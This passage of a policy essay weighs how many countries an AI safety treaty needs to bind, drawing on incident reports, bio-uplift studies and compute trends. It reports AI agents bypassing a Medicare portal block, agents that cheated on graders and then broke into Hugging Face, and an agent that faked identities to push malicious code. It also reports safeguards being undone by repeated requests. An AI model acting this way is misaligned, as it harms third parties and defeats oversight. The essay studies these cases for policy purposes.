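Some of these criticisms apply only to certain treaties. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would count chips and FLOP, so they could tell whether a company had broken the rules without first settling what "aligned" means, although the limits on research would still be very hard to check. Part of the Lawfare essay is also out of date. McBride and Thierer wrote that companies had refused to give safety institutes early access to their models, but American developers can now give the federal government such access. They also thought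 AI unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, but they made that judgement in January 2025, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

McBride and Thierer conclude that the United States should stay ahead and refuse binding limits. Someone who shares their doubts about treaties could instead conclude that, if dangerous AI will spread anyway, governments should make its misuse less harmful. They could repair flaws in the software that hospitals and power networks use, test sewage for new diseases, improve ventilation in public buildings and stockpile protective masks. Governments can take these measures without a rival's agreement. The measures help protect against criminals, cheating governments and accidents, and many would be useful even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than people fear.

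Hugging Face offers a small example. Its co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that after OpenAI's agents attacked, "we defended ourselves with AI". The company used a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, so safety rules that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping their victims. The defence limited the damage, but the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems before anyone stopped them.

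#### When attack is cheaper than defence

The MIRI researchers answer that some attacks are cheaper than any defence against them. A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker may need to make only a little of it, while the defenders have to protect everyone it could infect. The same imbalance exists for anything that spreads by itself. In a hypothetical case where an attack cost $1 million and protection cost $10 for each of the world's 8.1 billion people, the defenders would have to spend about 80,000 times as much as the attacker.

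The defence could still be worth the $81 billion. If a pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion, a defence that cut the chance of one by one percentage point would save $100 billion on average. It is harder to say whether affordable defences would be enough against the worst attacks.

Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. Better ventilation halves that number, and early detection cuts what is left by 40 per cent. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 new ones, and an outbreak that starts with 100 people dies out after about 1,000 cases in total. Now suppose someone designs a pathogen that each infected person would pass to eight others without these defences. The defences reduce that to 2.4, so an outbreak that starts with 100 people produces more than 600,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. They would only slow the spread of this pathogen, though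 that might give scientists time to develop a vaccine.

Computer networks are easier to defend in one way, because a programmer can write a fix once and everyone can copy it. But each hospital still has to install the fix, and if 99 per cent of 10,000 hospitals do, an attacker can still target the other 100.

Loss of control is even harder to defend against. People who expect a superintelligence to outthink all its opponents do not believe that patched software would contain it for long. Defences look much more promising against systems like the agents of 2026, which people managed to stop.

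A country cannot always defend itself alone, either. Norway can repair its own networks, but it may learn of a new disease abroad only when doctors there detect it and their government reports it. Norway could pay for laboratories in poorer countries without a treaty, but it could not make a secretive government share their findings. China, for example, initially withheld information about SARS.

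### What these alternatives assume about spread and denial

A supplier club depends most heavily on denying outsiders what they need to build dangerous AI. Its supporters must assume that dangerous AI will keep requiring inputs that only a few countries can provide, that those countries will stay united, and that outsiders cannot smuggle, steal or replace what they are refused. They must also assume that nobody will publish a model dangerous enough to make the chip ban irrelevant, since running such a model would take far less hardware than training it.

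National law can work without cutting off any country's supplies as long as the dangerous laboratories are in a few countries whose governments are willing to regulate them even while competing with each other. If American legislators will not restrain their companies until China restrains its own, national law will need at least an agreement between the two countries. Once a capable laboratory opens in a country with weak laws, the others will have to bring that country into an agreement or cut off its supplies.

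People who rely on defence can accept that AI capability will spread and that attempts to deny access to it will eventually fail. But they must assume that good defences exist against the worst attacks, that governments will pay for them, and that defenders will get them in time. Slowing the spread would give defenders more time. For example, if software companies got a model that finds software flaws a year before criminals did, they would have a year to find and repair the flaws in their products.

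## Whether harm from AI in one country reaches others

The case for binding nearly every country starts from the premise that harm from AI can cross borders, which could happen in three ways:

- Remote misuse: an attacker in one country uses a model hosted in another to attack people in a third.
- Self-spreading harm: someone uses AI to make a pathogen or a destructive computer program, which then travels from country to country by itself.
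- Trespass by an agent: an AI agent enters foreign computer systems without permission from their owners, although nobody told it to.

Developers and governments have reported cases of remote misuse and trespass since 2025. No known outbreak has involved a pathogen that AI helped to make, so the evidence on that danger comes from experiments and tests.

### An attack through a hosted model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its AI model, Claude, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies "across multiple countries", and broke into a handful of them.

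People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. The operators got its help by pretending to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude slowed them down by sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them and alerting affected organisations.

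The targets were in several countries, so at least one must have been outside the United States, where Anthropic is based. But Anthropic does not name the countries, so all the successful break-ins may have been in one country. Anthropic also does not explain in the report how it identified the sponsor.

If Anthropic is right about the sponsor, the case involved an American company's model and the Chinese state. A treaty between those two countries could have required the United States to make companies watch for such accounts and China to stop sponsoring such attacks, so the case gives little reason to bind a third country. A criminal group could try the same thing from almost anywhere with an internet connection. The company hosting the model could cut the group off, but not if the group ran a copy of the model on its own computers.

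### Agents that entered other people's systems

#### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health care in Australia used a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

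The damage appears to have been small, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government has found evidence that it reached patient records. Investigators also checked three other Australian websites the agent may have visited and found that it had viewed only public information there.

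The delay in reporting the breach was more serious. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the wait and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, took another five days to report it to the national cybersecurity centre. Emails and texts later revealed further delays in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

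Nobody had chosen the Medicare portal as a hacking target. Cyprus Mail describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Anthropic had already reported that Claude gained access to government agencies during the espionage campaign, but people had chosen those targets.

#### Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 did much more damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had not switched on all the protections it uses for customers. The test was also extremely hard. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly.

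Agents stuck on those tasks began to share information through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network. They got onto the internet and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They first broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and then into Hugging Face. There they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

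The attack could not have raised the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the answers they needed by cheating, but reasoned that the grading system would also check how they had reached those answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, about a week after the main intrusion. The company already had software that monitored its models' reasoning but had not been running it on these tests. It says the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had improved that version with the benefit of hindsight.

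Most of this account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore does not cover the Medicare breach or the training runs in May and June, when the agents first learned to get around restrictions.

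OpenAI says that the agents took login details from Hugging Face servers in four regions. The incident shows that agents can get from their developer's network into another company's, and many companies have networks that cover several countries. OpenAI does not say which countries the servers were in, so the incident alone does not prove that harm crossed a border.

#### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The exercise was supposed to take place on a simulated network, but AISI gave the agents access to the real internet and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure everything the models could do.

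In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company offers only to vetted partners, took 17 of them, in nine of the 43 runs AISI gave it, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The researchers linked all 19 cases to "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Most came from one agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several online identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

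The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic three days later and stopped every run within about an hour. They found that mistakes in the instructions had sometimes made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, though some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. AISI does not yet know when or to what extent the main agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

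Anthropic and Meta have also revealed that their models hacked other organisations during testing, as The Straits Times reports.

| Case | Developer of the model | Who ran it, and from where | Where the harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic (US) | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | A handful of organisations; countries not named |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI, an American company | Australia |
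| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI, an American company | Modal's customer and Hugging Face; countries not named |
| Test runs, July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI (US) | AISI, in the United Kingdom | Attempts against people and organisations online; no real-world harm found |

### Which countries these cases give a reason to bind

In the Medicare breach, an American company's AI agent entered an Australian government system, which is the clearest evidence that harm from AI can cross a border. Australia was a victim, like Fiji in the earlier example. That supports Australia's claim to a say in a treaty, but not the argument that a treaty should bind it as a source of harm.

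The useful duties would have fallen on the United States, which could have required its developers to monitor their agents and warn foreign victims quickly.

OpenAI discovered this breach in August. If American law had required it to warn a foreign government within 72 hours of discovering a breach, the Australian government would have heard by 3 September at the latest, at least a week earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach, and only better monitoring could have done that.

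The United States could impose both duties through its own law or a treaty with China, without Australia's signature. Australia might still want to join so that it could object if American officials failed to enforce them.

The British test runs are different because a British government institute ran American models and chose the settings. Britain was therefore the source of an attempted attack with models that nobody there had trained. A country can evidently be a source if people in it have access to a capable model with its safeguards off.

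Even so, the incident is weak evidence for binding nearly every country. AISI could turn off the filters only because Anthropic and OpenAI trusted it to do so. The companies could withdraw that permission or attach conditions, such as live monitoring of every test, and the United States could order them to. An American rule could therefore have prevented the incident whether or not Britain had joined a treaty.

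### How close the incidents came to a catastrophe

No deaths are reported in these four cases, and people eventually stopped or discovered all of the activity. The cases show that harm can spread between organisations and countries, but a safety treaty is meant to prevent far greater damage.

The incidents may make AI look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. In two of them, the testers had deliberately removed safeguards and given the agents hacking tasks, some of which seemed impossible. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the rate at which agents compromised infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The Medicare breach makes this less reassuring because, although it also happened during an internal evaluation, the agent had only been asked to look up statistics.

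Other details suggest the danger could grow. AISI says the attack failed only narrowly in several cases, because a person was paying attention. With a more persuasive agent or a busier maintainer, it might have succeeded. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and said its models' abilities could now allow a real loss of control.

Four minor incidents without a catastrophe are consistent with both a very low risk and an alarming one. If each incident had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic, there would still be about a 41 per cent chance (0.8<sup>4</sup>) that none of the four did.

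Some people who know the technology well think the risk is high. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times. These are personal judgements, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.

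### Pathogens made with AI's help

Once a contagious disease is spreading, it will probably cross a border. Suppose each infected person has a 0.5 per cent chance of flying abroad while infectious. By the time 100 people have caught the disease, the chance that at least one of them has carried it to another country is

1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 39 per cent.

After 1,000 infections it is more than 99 per cent. A destructive computer program can spread even faster. In June 2017, NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies in many countries within hours and badly disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk.

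So there is little doubt that this kind of harm would reach other countries. It is uncertain whether AI makes it more likely that someone will cause such harm. For biological weapons, the two most useful pieces of evidence are a laboratory trial with beginners and a developer's tests with experts.

#### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

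The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the chatbots ran without their safety filters. The researchers set five tasks, using a kind of virus that does not cause disease. The main question was how many people would complete the three tasks that formed the core sequence. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

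Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with chatbots either cutting beginners' success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

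The trial's results were imprecise because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some signs pointed to a modest benefit from chatbots. About 69 per cent of the chatbot group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

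The chatbots often gave wrong answers when the work required particular genetic sequences or materials, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

#### Anthropic's tests with experts

In June 2026 Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a newer model and more capable users. Its *System Card* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could give them substantial help with chemical or biological weapons.

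Anthropic uses two thresholds for this danger. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold, though it says this is hard to establish with confidence. It thinks the model falls short of the higher one, but considers this much less clear than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

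The evidence closest to the higher threshold came from an exercise on protecting crops. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI, and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imagined plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams. The judges estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

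Six teams are too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters. All of them used Mythos 5, so the judges could only estimate how much time it saved. In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic did not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory, so it does not know whether they would work.

Anthropic is judging its own product. It has a commercial reason to play down the danger, although a reputation for building extremely powerful models may also help its business. It rates the overall risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

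#### What this means for membership

Hong and colleagues studied beginners doing physical work with models from mid-2025, while Anthropic studied mostly trained people making plans with a model from 2026. Any of those differences could explain why one found little benefit and the other found a lot, so the two results shouldn't be used to measure how much AI improved in a year.

Neither study can show how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is. The trial's participants worked on separate tasks rather than a whole project, in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. Anthropic's teams never had to make what they had planned. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

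How many countries a treaty needs to bind depends partly on whom AI helps most. If it mainly helps well-funded teams of scientists, attacks would most likely come from governments and large organisations in only some countries. If it also enables a person with an undergraduate degree to make a known pathogen, an attack could begin almost anywhere, and the case for binding nearly every country becomes much stronger. The trial found no clear evidence that chatbots had given beginners that ability by mid-2025. Anthropic treats Mythos 5, like many of its earlier models, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, so it blocks such help in the version it sells to the public.

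## How soon dangerous capabilities reach other countries

The case for binding nearly every country also depends on dangerous capabilities spreading beyond the United States and China. People elsewhere can get these capabilities by running a model that somebody else trained, which takes a copy of the model and perhaps a single server. They can also train their own, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and researchers who know how to use them.

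The two routes call for different treaty rules. A limit on training would not affect a model that is already on someone's computer in Nigeria or Peru. To prevent its misuse, either a treaty would have had to stop the developer from publishing it, or the local police would have to stop the person using it.

### Running a model that someone else published

People in any country can download an open-weight model on the day its developer publishes it. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, would be a 500-gigabyte file and take a little over an hour to download at one gigabit a second. It would fit in the memory of a server with eight H100 chips, which cost about $250,000 in 2025. The MIRI researchers' draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored, so that server would not be inspected.

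Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign and close the accounts behind it because every request passed through computers it controlled. Someone who has a model's weights can run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see the requests.

Before publishing a model, a developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* When V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers repeated the request a few times until it complied. A developer that later finds a flaw in its safeguards cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

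#### How far published models trail the best ones

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compares models on an index that combines many standard tests. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

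The true gap may be wider. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months rather than four. Part of that difference may come from testers' use of outside hosting services, some of which may run open-weight models badly.

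In July 2026, AISI estimated that the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as a model Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as an Anthropic model from nearly seven months earlier.

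AISI tested only cyber abilities and warns against drawing conclusions about others. Its estimate therefore does not show how soon a published model could help someone make a pathogen, which matters more for the argument that an attack could begin almost anywhere. AISI also says that open-weight models may not follow the large jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

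Later results suggest that open-weight models are still improving but remain well behind. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, covered Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

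The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also shrinks over time. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A smaller model may do well on popular tests without having all the knowledge of the larger one. Even so, a treaty that relied on finding large computing clusters would do little to stop people from running such models at home.

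#### Which countries could stop publication

The open-weight models that scored highest on these cyber tests all came from Chinese companies, and American companies publish weights too. An agreement between the United States and China not to publish dangerous models could stop most of the current supply of such models, even if no other country signed. But the American government's current voluntary framework for reviewing models before release does not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

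An agreement between the United States and China would work only until a developer in a third country trained and published a model as dangerous as theirs. After that, every government would have to deal with people using the model on its own territory. How many countries a treaty must bind to prevent publication therefore depends on how many have developers able to train such a model.

### Who might train the next dangerous model

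Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Developers in several other countries have also trained large language models.

The French company Mistral published Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024. The model scores 121 on Epoch's index, against 126 for the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out 13 months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so Mistral was roughly a year behind GPT-4. Epoch estimates that training Mixtral took 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, though it labels this estimate speculative. That is about a ninth of GPT-4's total, but more than twice the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training.

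In the United Arab Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in May 2023. It scores only 104, far below GPT-4. Four months later the institute released Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, which it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, so the run took about

6 × 180 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

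In 2025, South Korea's government chose five teams, including ones from LG, Naver and SK Telecom, to compete to build national models. India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to do similar work. Other companies that have built models include Cohere in Canada, Preferred Networks in Japan, and Sber and Yandex in Russia.

These developers can build on other companies' models. In 2025 Sarvam built Sarvam-M on a model that Mistral had published, and a university in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think on one from China's Alibaba. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, but the results depend heavily on the original model's quality.

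Mistral's and Falcon's scores are more than two years old, so they don't show how far France or the Emirates lags now. MIRI estimates that the next developer would need a couple of years. A firm test of that estimate would compare each country's best model in late 2026 on the same index. The older training runs still allow a rough check, because researchers have estimated how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls.

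### How quickly the computing requirement falls

If a capability needs *C* operations today, and better methods and data cut that requirement by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs

*C* ÷ *r<sup>t</sup>*.

The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a dangerous capability needs a run of that size today, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of *r* each year, then a run one-hundredth the size (10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) will be enough in log 100 ÷ log *r* years. That time depends heavily on *r*, and estimates of *r* vary widely.

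The most commonly cited estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a 2.7-fold fall each year, which others round up to three.

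Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold fall each year in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, but different ways of fitting the data gave results from no fall to a fiftyfold one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least computing power. Averaging the results gives a 16-fold or 60-fold fall each year, depending on the method. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and 200.

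Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely reveal how much computing power they used, and a trend line may be based on only a few models. Some trend lines have implied an absurd 30,000-fold fall in a year.

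| Yearly fall in the requirement | Source of the rate | Range given for the rate | Years for the requirement to fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Years across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.8 to 6.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 to 7.9 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 to 50 | 2.6 | 1.2 to never |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2 to 50 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
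| 16-fold | MIRI | 2 to 200 (forecast for the following year) | 1.7 | 0.9 to 6.6 |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied the main stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. The MIRI post also counts later stages, in which developers teach a model to reason or carry out tasks. It measures how cheaply followers can match a level others have already reached, which is probably easier than reaching it first. Its rate is therefore more relevant to countries catching up, although the post covers only about two years of models.

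#### What a run of that size takes

A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is small enough for many organisations. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 1,000 H100 chips would need

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 29 days.

The same cluster would take eight years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the 2025 price, 1,000 of the chips would cost about $31 million, not counting the building, power and staff. Many governments could afford that if they could get the chips.

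Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as it did the year before. If the computing power needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, the cost of that capability would fall 3.9-fold a year. It would then fall 100-fold in 3.4 years, instead of the 4.2 years it would take if hardware prices stayed the same.

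Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 suggests that a training run between these two sizes can already produce a model close to the recent frontier. The model, released in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and scores 148 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150 and used roughly 11 times as much training compute, though the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. The 1,000 chips could have completed Moonshot's run in about 170 days.

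But a newcomer with 1,000 chips could not simply repeat what Moonshot did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) use much more computing power on experiments than on the final run. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, which may explain part of Moonshot's efficiency.

#### Checking MIRI's estimate

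Suppose the leaders stop at a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the next developer can only do a training run as large as Mixtral's in 2024, which was about 43 times smaller. The developer would catch up in about 3.4 years if the compute needed for that capability fell threefold each year, 2.1 years if it fell sixfold and 1.4 years if it fell 16-fold. With a run ten times as large as Mixtral's, it would catch up in about 16, 10 and 6 months at those same rates.

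MIRI's estimate of a couple of years is therefore plausible for a developer that stays small, but probably too long for one that can buy many more chips while the leaders are stopped. If developers in other capable countries had the money, chips and will to continue, a halt by the United States and China would need those countries to join within a year or two.

In the longer term, the number of possible developers could become very large. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits based on computing power would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. One H100, a much more powerful chip, can perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. If the computation needed for a capability fell threefold each year, one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would reach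 that level in about eight years. It would take about five years if the yearly fall were sixfold, and three if it were 16-fold.

#### Why small developers may benefit less

These calculations assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Past improvements have mostly favoured large runs, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Epoch describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A country limited to small runs might have gained much less from the switch than OpenAI did.

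If the size of a run matters that much, some of the fast rates reflect the growth of the leaders' data centres as well as new ideas. The experiment's results imply an improvement of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At that rate, a 100-fold fall would take nearly six years. But the researchers tested runs of no more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so they had to extrapolate to runs at least 100,000 times larger than any they tested.

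Developers that are behind may also lack the leaders' methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the computing power developers needed for the same result has differed by up to 61-fold. If its efficiency improved sixfold a year, the least efficient developer would need 2.3 years to match the most efficient one's current level. The paper attributes part of the efficiency gains to methods that companies keep secret, so know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume.

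### If the leaders stop, do the followers stop too?

People who doubt that the spread of capabilities is a reason to bind many countries can point out that the frontier moves too. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, today's frontier capability would take 2.6 years to come within reach of a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run. By then, at the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, the leaders' largest runs would be about 60 times as big as today's. A criminal in another country would be using an old capability against defenders with much stronger models.

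That is a reasonable argument against panic if the race continues, but supporters of a halt cannot rely on it. If the United States and China stop, their defenders stop getting stronger models, and a developer elsewhere can catch up.

A halt might slow that developer down, however, because followers learn from the leaders. They hire researchers from leading companies, reconstruct published ideas and train their models on a frontier model's answers, a method often called distillation. For example, academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch's newsletter. The newsletter estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

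After a halt, the leaders would produce no new methods for others to copy and no stronger models to learn from. If that cut the yearly improvement from sixfold to twofold, a 100-fold fall would take 6.6 years instead of 2.6. The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as training in order to bring about such a slowdown.

But whatever the leaders had already published would remain available after the halt, and their existing models could keep answering questions. Followers could use both to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and would lose that help only beyond it. Developers outside the treaty could also do their own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that people who face a lasting limit on computing power might get better at using small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

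Doubters also argue that defenders get the strongest models first. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. A lead of four to seven months may be enough to patch a web browser, but not to improve the ventilation in a country's public buildings before an open-weight model can help with a pathogen.

Even in cybersecurity, a few months may not be enough. A critic of open release told The Next Web that ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. On 29 October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The code for the fixes was already public, but Firefox's users had not yet received the update.

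## Whether states outside a treaty can be denied the means

The case for near-universal participation also assumes that nobody can reliably keep advanced chips from countries that stay outside a treaty. The best evidence on this comes from China, where the United States has restricted sales of its most capable AI chips since October 2022.

### How a chip gets made

Nvidia designs the H100 in California but relies on companies in several countries to manufacture it.

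| Step | Main locations | Examples of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | United States | Nvidia, AMD |
| Building the machines that make it | Netherlands, Japan, United States | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Supplying silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Japan | Shin-Etsu, JSR |
| Printing the circuits | Taiwan | TSMC |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
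| Joining processor and memory in one package | Taiwan | TSMC |

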